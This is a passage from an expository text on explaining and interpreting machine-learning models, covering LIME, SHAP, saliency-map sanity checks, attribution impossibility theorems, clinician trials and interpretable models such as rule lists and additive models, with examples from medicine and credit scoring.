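Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box in the neighbourhood of one case. It only needs to be able to run the black box:

1. The user describes the case by features a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of a photograph.
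2. The program creates thousands of variants by removing random words or greying out random patches, and runs each variant through the black box.
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles the original.
4. It picks a few features, perhaps ten, and fits a linear regression g to the black box's outputs f by minimising Σ weight × (f − g)².

The regression's coefficients are the explanation. A positive coefficient means that the feature's presence raised the predicted probability in this neighbourhood.

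LIME can reveal that a model scores well by relying on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). Most members of the public who saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions picked the one that worked better on the websites.

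In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without the explanations, but the change is large. Snow is the same kind of shortcut as the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

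LIME works poorly when the black box is strongly curved even close to the case, because no linear model will describe it well there. Greying out patches also can't reveal that a classifier relies on the colour tone of the whole picture. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the explanations are uncertain. The variants are random, and someone has to choose how quickly the weights fall as variants become less similar to the original.

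### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a baseline, the average prediction when nothing is known about the patient. They then reveal the patient's inputs one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected prediction. Because the change depends on the order, an input's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

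φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. This gives each input one number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values split a prediction into such a sum while meeting three conditions. The parts must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before with every combination of the other inputs. LIME with its usual settings can violate the first or third condition.

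M inputs have 2ᴹ possible sets, or about nine quintillion for the pneumonia network with 63 inputs, so programs estimate the Shapley values from a sample of sets. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs a regression like LIME's, with weights chosen so that its coefficients are the Shapley values.

Correlated inputs create a harder problem, because the program has to fill in the inputs that are not in S. Suppose a network predicts 1 when x₁ is 1 and 0 otherwise. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 1 for half the patients. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 0.5. If the program infers x₁ from x₂, each input gets 0.25, even though the network never uses x₂. If it fills in the two independently, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, which describes the network correctly. But the program then has to run the network on patients who could not exist, where its behaviour may be arbitrary.

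### Two models with the same Shapley values

Even with independent inputs, Shapley values can omit what a doctor most wants to know. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are risk factors, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the baseline patient has neither. One model predicts a risk of f = x₁x₂, and another predicts g = (x₁ + x₂)/2.

| | f = x₁x₂ | g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with both factors | 1 | 1 |
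| Shapley value of each factor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction after removing one factor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prediction with neither factor | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added, can give identical explanations for models that behave differently. Suppose a patient has two risk factors. Model f predicts a risk of 1 only when both are present, while model g adds 0.5 for each. In f, the first factor added contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so each averages 0.5. In g, each contributes 0.5 in either order. A doctor who can treat only one of the factors would see the same explanation for both models, but treating it would remove all of the predicted risk in f and only half in g.

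Whether LIME can tell these models apart depends on its settings. If it gives equal weight to all four combinations of the factors, its coefficients are 0.5 for both models. If it gives almost no weight to the patient with neither factor, the coefficients are close to 1 for f and remain 0.5 for g.

### Saliency maps

Explanations for images are usually saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the prediction. The simplest map uses the gradient, which is how quickly the score for a diagnosis changes as each pixel gets brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages them along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, then multiplies by the difference in brightness between the two at each pixel. GradCAM uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarser heatmap.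 Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the ReLU units.

If f and g above also accept values between 0 and 1, their gradients differ at the patient with both factors (1 for each factor in f, 0.5 in g). Integrated Gradients, like SHAP, gives 0.5 for each factor in both functions.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that it is unsafe to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights something sensible, as people often do. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't be explaining what the original network learned.

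Gradients and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, gave almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The signs of its values changed almost immediately, but a viewer could still see the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures that look much like some of these maps. A heatmap that follows the edge of a lung is therefore weak evidence that the network's prediction depended on the lung.

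*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the 2018 tests depend on the images used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and passed. The 2018 tests are therefore weaker grounds for rejecting a method outright. But a method that works on artificial pictures may still fail on an X-ray, where nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

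### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have been offered a loan if their income had been £45,000. A program can find such a change by searching for the case closest to the original for which the model gives the desired answer. The lender can explain its decision this way without revealing the model or requiring the applicant to understand it.

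A prediction may have several equally close counterfactuals. In the small alarm network from the section on rule extraction, inputs of 0.4 and 0.9 raise an alarm, and lowering either input by 0.1 would stop it. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several counterfactuals and considering what the person can change. For the two risk-factor models, suppose a clinic treats anyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.4. Removing either factor takes the patient below the threshold under f, but both must be removed under g. A counterfactual therefore gives the doctor the information that the Shapley values left out.

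Wachter and colleagues stress that these statements describe the model and may not be true of the world. According to the pneumonia models, for example, a patient with asthma would have been at higher risk without the asthma. A doctor should not act on that, but it would help an auditor find the model's error.

### When explanations disagree

Practitioners often get different explanations when they run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often met this problem. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

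Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. Their measures included the share of the most important features that two methods had in common, and whether those features appeared in the same order. For a network trained on data describing criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

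On images, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some disagreements between explanation methods are harmless because the methods measure different things. In the risk-factor example, the gradient and the Shapley value of f differ, and both are correct. But users may not know which measure they need. When Krishna and colleagues asked researchers and data scientists how they would resolve such disagreements, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that they didn't know.

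### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that better settings alone would not fix the problem. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each input gets the value it would get on its own.

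Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the prediction. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to it. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's chances of being right about the two kinds of network, each taken for the network on which it does worst. For any model class flexible enough to include typical neural networks, the theorem states that

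specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does just as well, since it is right half the time in both cases. The proof relies on changing a network far from the patient. Completeness makes the attribution depend on the network's behaviour all the way back to the baseline, so these changes can give the input any attribution without altering the network near the patient. Two networks can therefore share an attribution even though, near the patient, the output of one rises and the output of the other falls.

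Even in a very simple model, an input that affects the prediction can have a SHAP value of zero. In a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. A patient with average blood pressure therefore gets a value of zero for it, even if blood pressure has the largest weight in the model. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for concluding from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

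The theorem covers the worst case, and ordinary training might avoid producing worst-case networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets. On images every method was close to guessing, though this test is less relevant to doctors because it treated single pixels as features.

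Two other papers show that correlated inputs alone can make attributions fail. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" now means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. If two blood tests carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking would then have to differ between the networks, so it could not be stable. Avoiding this conflict requires leaving the two tests unranked. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to whole groups can succeed. A doctor might well accept "kidney function" as an explanation without needing to know which of two blood tests the network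 used.

### Narrower questions

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the network directly. In the risk-factor example, a doctor who wants to know what treating one factor would do can set that factor to 0 and run the model again.

They also give a method, with a guarantee, for checking whether a network is sensitive to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The method tries random values of the suspect inputs and reports sensitivity if the output changes by more than a chosen amount. It never raises a false alarm. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs give at least a 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output when ten pixels may each vary by 5%. By the same formula, five runs are enough for one pixel. Because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of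 inputs, the method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for a general search.

An inaccurate attribution can still lead people to suspect a problem with a model. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting", people could see that the word should not matter, even if LIME had not measured its effect accurately, and they could confirm the problem by retraining the classifier without it. The theorems matter more when someone acts on an attribution without such a check, for example by telling a patient which risk factor to change.

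### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

An accurate explanation is useful in a hospital only if clinicians make better decisions with it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. The first two cases had no model predictions. In the next six, everyone saw predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-rays as explanations.

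The biased models relied on irrelevant facts. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density. The table gives the percentage-point change in diagnostic accuracy from the baseline of 73.0%.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
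|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, adding heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obviously faulty, since they highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease.

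The students in the husky experiment were much better than the clinicians at spotting a bad model. They had studied machine learning and were looking for faults, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients. Snow is also easier to recognise as irrelevant than a patch of bone on an X-ray. But hospitals would mostly show explanations to people in the clinicians' position. The clinicians in the trial were relatively young and answered a web survey, so clinicians on a ward could behave differently.

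### Average effects across studies

Other studies suggest that explanations usually add little to the benefit of a model's predictions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of many experiments. People given both predictions and explanations did better than people without help, but only slightly better than people given predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

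It is uncertain how much explanations help doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Methods that assign importance to parts of an image tended to improve clinicians' opinion of a model, but their effects on clinicians' decisions were less clear. Explanations that show similar past cases or use medical concepts looked more promising in several studies, although Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile.

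Many developers do not test how explanations affect decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of medical imaging. Fifteen did not mention explainability, and none tested whether explanations influenced a clinical decision.

Some studies are exceptions to the small average effect. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports that domain experts performed better with explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that lay people reading radiology reports also made more accurate decisions with explanations.

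The results may be mixed because an explanation helps only when it contains something the user doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments to test this idea. All three types of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but explanations hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little relevant information that people had missed. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that provide the information they missed. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should also study how people learn to work with a model, which people may have little chance to do in a short experiment.

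A hospital may gain more by changing how it combines the judgments of doctors and models than by explaining the model's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people explained advice with combining independent human and model judgments. Combining independent judgments was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to a model's advice brought no improvement, while combining independent judgments raised accuracy by three percentage points.

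### Features and circuits inside the network

LIME and SHAP treat the network as a black box, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what it computes at each step. They look for features, which are patterns of activity in the hidden units that stand for something recognisable, and for circuits, which are the connections through which some features produce others. They test a proposed explanation by changing the activity inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected.

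The alarm network is small enough to show this. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.5, both hidden units have the value 0.4, so they cancel out and there is no alarm. Setting h₂ to 0 produces an alarm, so h₂ suppresses the alarm when the first input is larger than the second. In 1998, Mak and Blanning similarly interpreted one of their three hidden units as the attractiveness of the market because it responded mainly to demand growth and a long product life. But they relied on the weights and did not test the interpretation by switching the unit off.

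In larger networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They have applied this method to medical models, including some for chest X-rays and tissue slides. In a pneumonia network, an engineer could look for a feature that identifies the hospital, switch it off and see which predictions change. A change would be stronger evidence of a shortcut than a heatmap. But finding one shortcut does not rule out others, and a feature that seems to represent fluid in the lungs may also respond to something else.

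### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its own prediction, but the explanation is another output of the model and may not describe how it reached the prediction. Such explanations can also be convincing without being helpful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only a model's predictions were more accurate than the model. The share was lower among participants who also read explanations designed to vary in persuasiveness, except when the wording was neutral.

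Written explanations can improve decisions if developers train them for that purpose. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this using data on how people decided after reading explanations. With the resulting explanations, people told human-written texts from AI-generated ones with 63.8% accuracy, compared with 50.2% with no explanation and 51% to 55% with five other kinds. A language model standing in for the participants reached 76.4% with the untrained explanations, while people stayed close to chance, so developers need to test explanations on the people who will use them. A gain in accuracy shows that the explanations are useful, but a separate test is needed to show that they match what the model computed.

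## Models built to be readable from the start

A hospital needs post-hoc explanations only if it uses a model that nobody can read. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a hospital rarely has to use such a model.

### Rudin's argument

1. An explanation that does not match a black box completely is sometimes wrong about it.
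2. On tabular data (one row per case, one column per measurement) with meaningful inputs, readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes.
3. Therefore, high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models.

Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Even an explanation that agrees closely with the model may mislead users about which features the model uses. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race,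 so race can help a linear model imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

Rudin's premise is slightly too strong. The exact rule lists that NN2Rules extracts are completely faithful, but too long to read. A counterfactual can be true of the model and still leave out most of what it does. But an explanation short enough to read usually omits or misstates something, and that is enough to support Rudin's argument.

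Rudin cites a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and fitting the models again. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this advantage.

Complicated models are also more prone to clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. A program called CORELS produced a rule list that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can check these rules in seconds and see that they don't include the seriousness of the current charge.

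A readable model is easy to justify when it is as accurate as the black box. When the black box is more accurate, the choice also depends on how much accuracy to give up for readability. Rudin's proposed mandate avoids that judgment because it would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

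### Fitting trees, rule lists and point scores

Older programs build a decision tree one test at a time, always adding the test that helps most at that step. Suppose patients develop a complication if and only if they take exactly one of two drugs, and half the patients take each drug, independently of the other. Neither drug predicts the complication on its own, so such a program has no useful first test, even though a tree that tests both drugs would classify every patient correctly.

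Newer programs score the tree as a whole. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give the quantity to minimise:

share of training cases misclassified + C × number of leaves

A leaf is an end point of the tree. With C = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. The penalty works like the one in an information criterion, except that the person building the tree chooses its size.

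There are too many trees and rule lists to try them all, so the programs discard large groups at once. Suppose a list's score is its error rate plus a penalty of 0.01 per rule, and the best list so far scores 0.20. If the first five rules of another list misclassify 15% of all cases, that list will score at least 0.20 whatever rules follow, so the program can skip every list that begins with those five rules. CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that programs can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets.

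For a point score, the program restricts the coefficients of a logistic regression to whole numbers, say from −10 to 10, and minimises

average cross-entropy + λ × number of inputs with non-zero points

Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression to whole numbers is easier than searching for the best whole-number score, but the result can be badly wrong. If three risk factors each have a coefficient of 0.4, all three round to zero, although a patient with all of them has 3.3 times the odds of a patient with none. Multiplying the coefficients by a constant before rounding helps, but Rudin warns that the scores still tend to be inaccurate. The search is hard because ten inputs already allow about 17 trillion scores. If the number of inputs is moderate, the program RiskSLIM can find the best score, or one close to it, within minutes, whereas one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months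 trying to build a score by hand.

### Additive models

An additive model replaces each straight line in logistic regression with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curve for age might be flat until 50 and then rise. A reader can plot every curve and read off how much each input adds to a patient's risk. A program can fit the curves by building each one from fixed pieces and penalising sharp bends, or by adding up many tiny trees, each using one input and correcting part of the remaining error.

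A model that adds up a separate curve for each input cannot represent two drugs that are dangerous only in combination. Caruana and colleagues therefore add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. Their program first fits the single curves, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. It keeps the top few and uses cross-validation to choose the number.

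### The asthma pattern found again

They applied this method to the 14,199 pneumonia patients, using 46 inputs. The program kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, which gave a model with 56 terms. Its AUC on 4,352 test patients was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model was about as good as the neural networks of the 1990s.

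Asthma lowered the predicted risk in the new model too, because the records reflected the intensive care these patients had received. Anyone reading the graphs could see this effect and remove it by setting the asthma term to zero. A neural network trained on the same records would very likely learn the same pattern, but it would have no single asthma term to inspect.

The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk about this work, the network from the 1990s had probably learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew, because the rule-learning program that exposed the asthma problem had produced no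 rules about them, so the researchers who rejected the network for fear of undiscovered patterns were probably right.

Another graph exposed a problem with the data. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none, apparently because the hospitals had coded every normal rate as 0. If a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would have to use a part of the curve that wasn't based on any data.

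Finding errors by reading the model still requires medical knowledge. The asthma graph looks wrong only to someone who knows that asthma is dangerous, and a harmful pattern that looks plausible could go unnoticed. If the builder tries to fix the model by deleting asthma from the data and fitting it again, correlated inputs such as chronic lung disease may take over part of asthma's effect. It is safer to keep asthma during fitting and remove its term afterwards.

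### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 FICO, a US credit-scoring company, ran a competition that required entrants to build a black-box model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. It combines the inputs into ten subscales and adds these up to get a final score. Its structure resembles a small neural network in which each hidden unit uses only one group of related inputs, so a neural network does not have to be a black box.

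In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin reports results for roughly 10,000 loan applicants. The readable model had an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806. The best black-box accuracy was 73%, from boosted trees (which add up many small trees), and the best black-box AUC was 0.80, from a two-layer neural network. These figures come from the team that built the readable model, and people may tune their own model more carefully than the models they compare it with. Even if all 10,000 applicants had been test cases, chance would move each accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. The readable and black-box models appear to perform about equally well, which is enough for Rudin's second premise.

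IBM won first prize with a model based on only six questions. Its accuracy was 71.8%, just two points lower, but its AUC was 0.62. A lender that only accepts or refuses applicants would lose little by using it, but one that sets interest rates by risk would lose a lot.

### Rashomon sets and noisy outcomes

Rudin's explanation for such ties is that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as all models f in a class with

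training error of f ≤ lowest training error in the class + θ

With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. If this set is large, it probably contains a readable model. For example, suppose a complicated curve predicts well, and so does every curve close to it. Some of these will be smoother, and one may be simple enough to read.

Noise in the outcomes makes the set larger. Suppose one model misclassifies 10% of patients and a simpler one 15%. If chance then reverses a fifth of the outcomes, their error rates become 26% and 29%, and the gap shrinks from five points to three. The rates also become harder to measure. With 500 test patients, the standard error of the better model's rate rises from 1.3 to 2.0 points.

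Semenova and colleagues trace how this leads analysts to simpler models:

1. Noise makes the error on each case more variable.
2. Performance on the training data therefore becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this in cross-validation and switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are close to the best one.

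They observed the fourth step in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. When they added noise to real data, cross-validation chose shallower trees, as expected.

The argument makes a good simple model likely but does not guarantee one. It assumes that simple models can come close to complicated ones, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that data with a very small Rashomon set are easy to construct. Simplicity may also offer less advantage as a dataset grows, because more cases let an analyst fit a complicated model reliably despite the noise.

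A large Rashomon set also has a drawback. D'Amour and colleagues' kidney networks performed about equally well but disagreed about patients, and equally accurate point scores can disagree too. With readable models, though, a doctor can at least compare them and reject those that make no medical sense.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that tested both types of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. Neither type was consistently better, but networks tended to perform better with larger datasets and more inputs, though their advantage narrowed over time. The review covers papers published up to November 2024, and most of the networks were ordinary layered ones.

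In a newer test on 300 tabular datasets, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking GA2Ms*) found that their additive model, which includes pairwise interactions, ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. In 40 datasets, they then removed a connected region of inputs from the training data to test on cases unlike any the model had learned from. The additive model lost less accuracy on those cases than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program. This is encouraging for hospitals whose patients differ from those in the training data.

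But an additive model with pairs may be hard to read. This model has a surface for every pair of inputs, so 46 inputs would produce 1,035 surfaces, and a version without pairs performed worse. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these surfaces are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pair's surface to a simple bell-shaped hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many inputs.

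Tabular foundation models are a more serious challenge to Rudin's second premise. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network trained on many artificial datasets. The user gives it a whole training table and a new case, and it returns a prediction without updating its weights. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still understand very little about how it computes its predictions.

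*TabTune* (2025) reports that such models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, and that TabPFN is also better calibrated. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's average score over 49 datasets was 0.854, compared with 0.828 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. Results on clinical data are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives these scores for the newer TabPFN-3:

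| Data | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.759 | 0.792 |

The leads on diabetes and heart disease are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, while the deficits in intensive care are larger.

None of these three comparisons tests TabPFN against readable models. But if a readable model only ties with boosted trees, and TabPFN beats them by 2 to 4 points, TabPFN would get 20 to 40 more cases right per 1,000. There is still good evidence that the gap between readable and black-box models is often negligible, but a builder can no longer show this for a new problem just by matching boosted trees.

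To make tabular foundation models easier to inspect, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces their last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. On 55 datasets, the modified models performed on par with existing foundation models. A doctor could see which past patients counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network gave them so much weight.

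### Testing whether a simpler class is good enough

Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, propose a statistical test of the null hypothesis that, on a particular dataset, a simple class of models contains one at least as good as any in a complex class. In the easiest version, the analyst fits one model from each class, measures how much higher the simple model's average error is on held-out cases, and divides that difference by its standard error. A ratio above 1.64 rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

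Suppose that among 1,000 held-out patients, the simple model alone misclassifies 60 and the black box alone misclassifies 40. The difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1, so the test rejects the simple class. With 200 patients and the same proportions, the standard error is 2.2 points and the test does not reject it. This second result would be only weak evidence that readability does not reduce accuracy, because the data would also be compatible with a true gap of five points.

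The result also depends on how well the analyst fits the simple model, because testing one model per class is valid only if that model performs nearly as well as the best in its class. A tree built one split at a time may fall well short, and the analyst could then reject all small trees because of one bad one.

### Entropic learning for small datasets

Studies with few patients and many measurements have little data to spare for such a test. The mathematician Illia Horenko and co-workers developed entropic learning for this situation. Builders often select inputs first and fit a model afterwards, but the first step may discard something that the second one needs. Entropic learning selects inputs, sorts patients into groups and predicts outcomes in a single optimisation. Bassetti, Pospíšil and Horenko (2024), in *On Entropic Learning from Noisy Time Series in the Small Data Regime*, describe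 a loss with three parts, which in simplified notation is

Σ W_d D_d + ε Σ W_d ln W_d + δ × cross-entropy

W_d is the weight of input d, and the weights add up to 1. D_d is the average squared distance between patients and the centre of their group, measured in input d. The cross-entropy is lower when members of a group share an outcome.

The second part, based on entropy, gives the method its name and controls how many inputs matter. When the groups are fixed, the best weight for each input is proportional to e^(−D_d/ε). If two inputs have distances of 0.1 and 0.5, their weights are 98% and 2% when ε is 0.1, but 60% and 40% when ε is 1.

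The program updates the groups, their centres, the weights and the outcome frequencies in turn, and no update can raise the loss. The result can still depend on the starting point. The finished model is fairly easy to read if it has few groups and inputs, because it consists of typical patients, the measurements that distinguish them, and the frequency of each outcome in each group.

*An Entropy-Optimal Path to Humble AI* (Bassetti, Pospíšil and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that adds a measure of confidence in each answer, based on how close the new case lies to the training data. This addresses a problem with ordinary networks, which can be extremely confident about cases far from their training data. But the score measures distance only in the inputs that the model found relevant, so it may miss a patient who is unusual in some other way. A patient close to the training data can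 also get a wrong prediction.

On an artificial problem where two of the six inputs were useful, the new model needed 15 parameters, while the best neural network needed 401. The new model generally matched or beat neural networks and tree ensembles on other artificial problems and in forecasting El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific. TabPFN also did well on several of these tasks. One set of artificial problems consisted of bell-shaped clusters, which suit a method that sorts cases into groups.

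Most of the published support comes from the method's developers. They have applied it to climate, biomedical and economic data, and *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) is another application to El Niño. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), a review, reports favourable published results for related methods but does not retest them. The developers offer the code for the 2025 version on request. Until other groups have compared it with well-tuned alternatives on clinical data, a hospital has little basis for preferring it to an additive model or a point score.

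### Images, text and signals

All these methods need inputs that are meaningful on their own. A rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 would be short but useless to a radiologist, and a rule about a single point in a heart trace would be no more useful. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks, and says this is because those tasks have little noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Medical images are harder to place. It is very uncertain whether a patient with a given X-ray will die, which should favour simple models, but the pixels are as hard to interpret as those in any other image.

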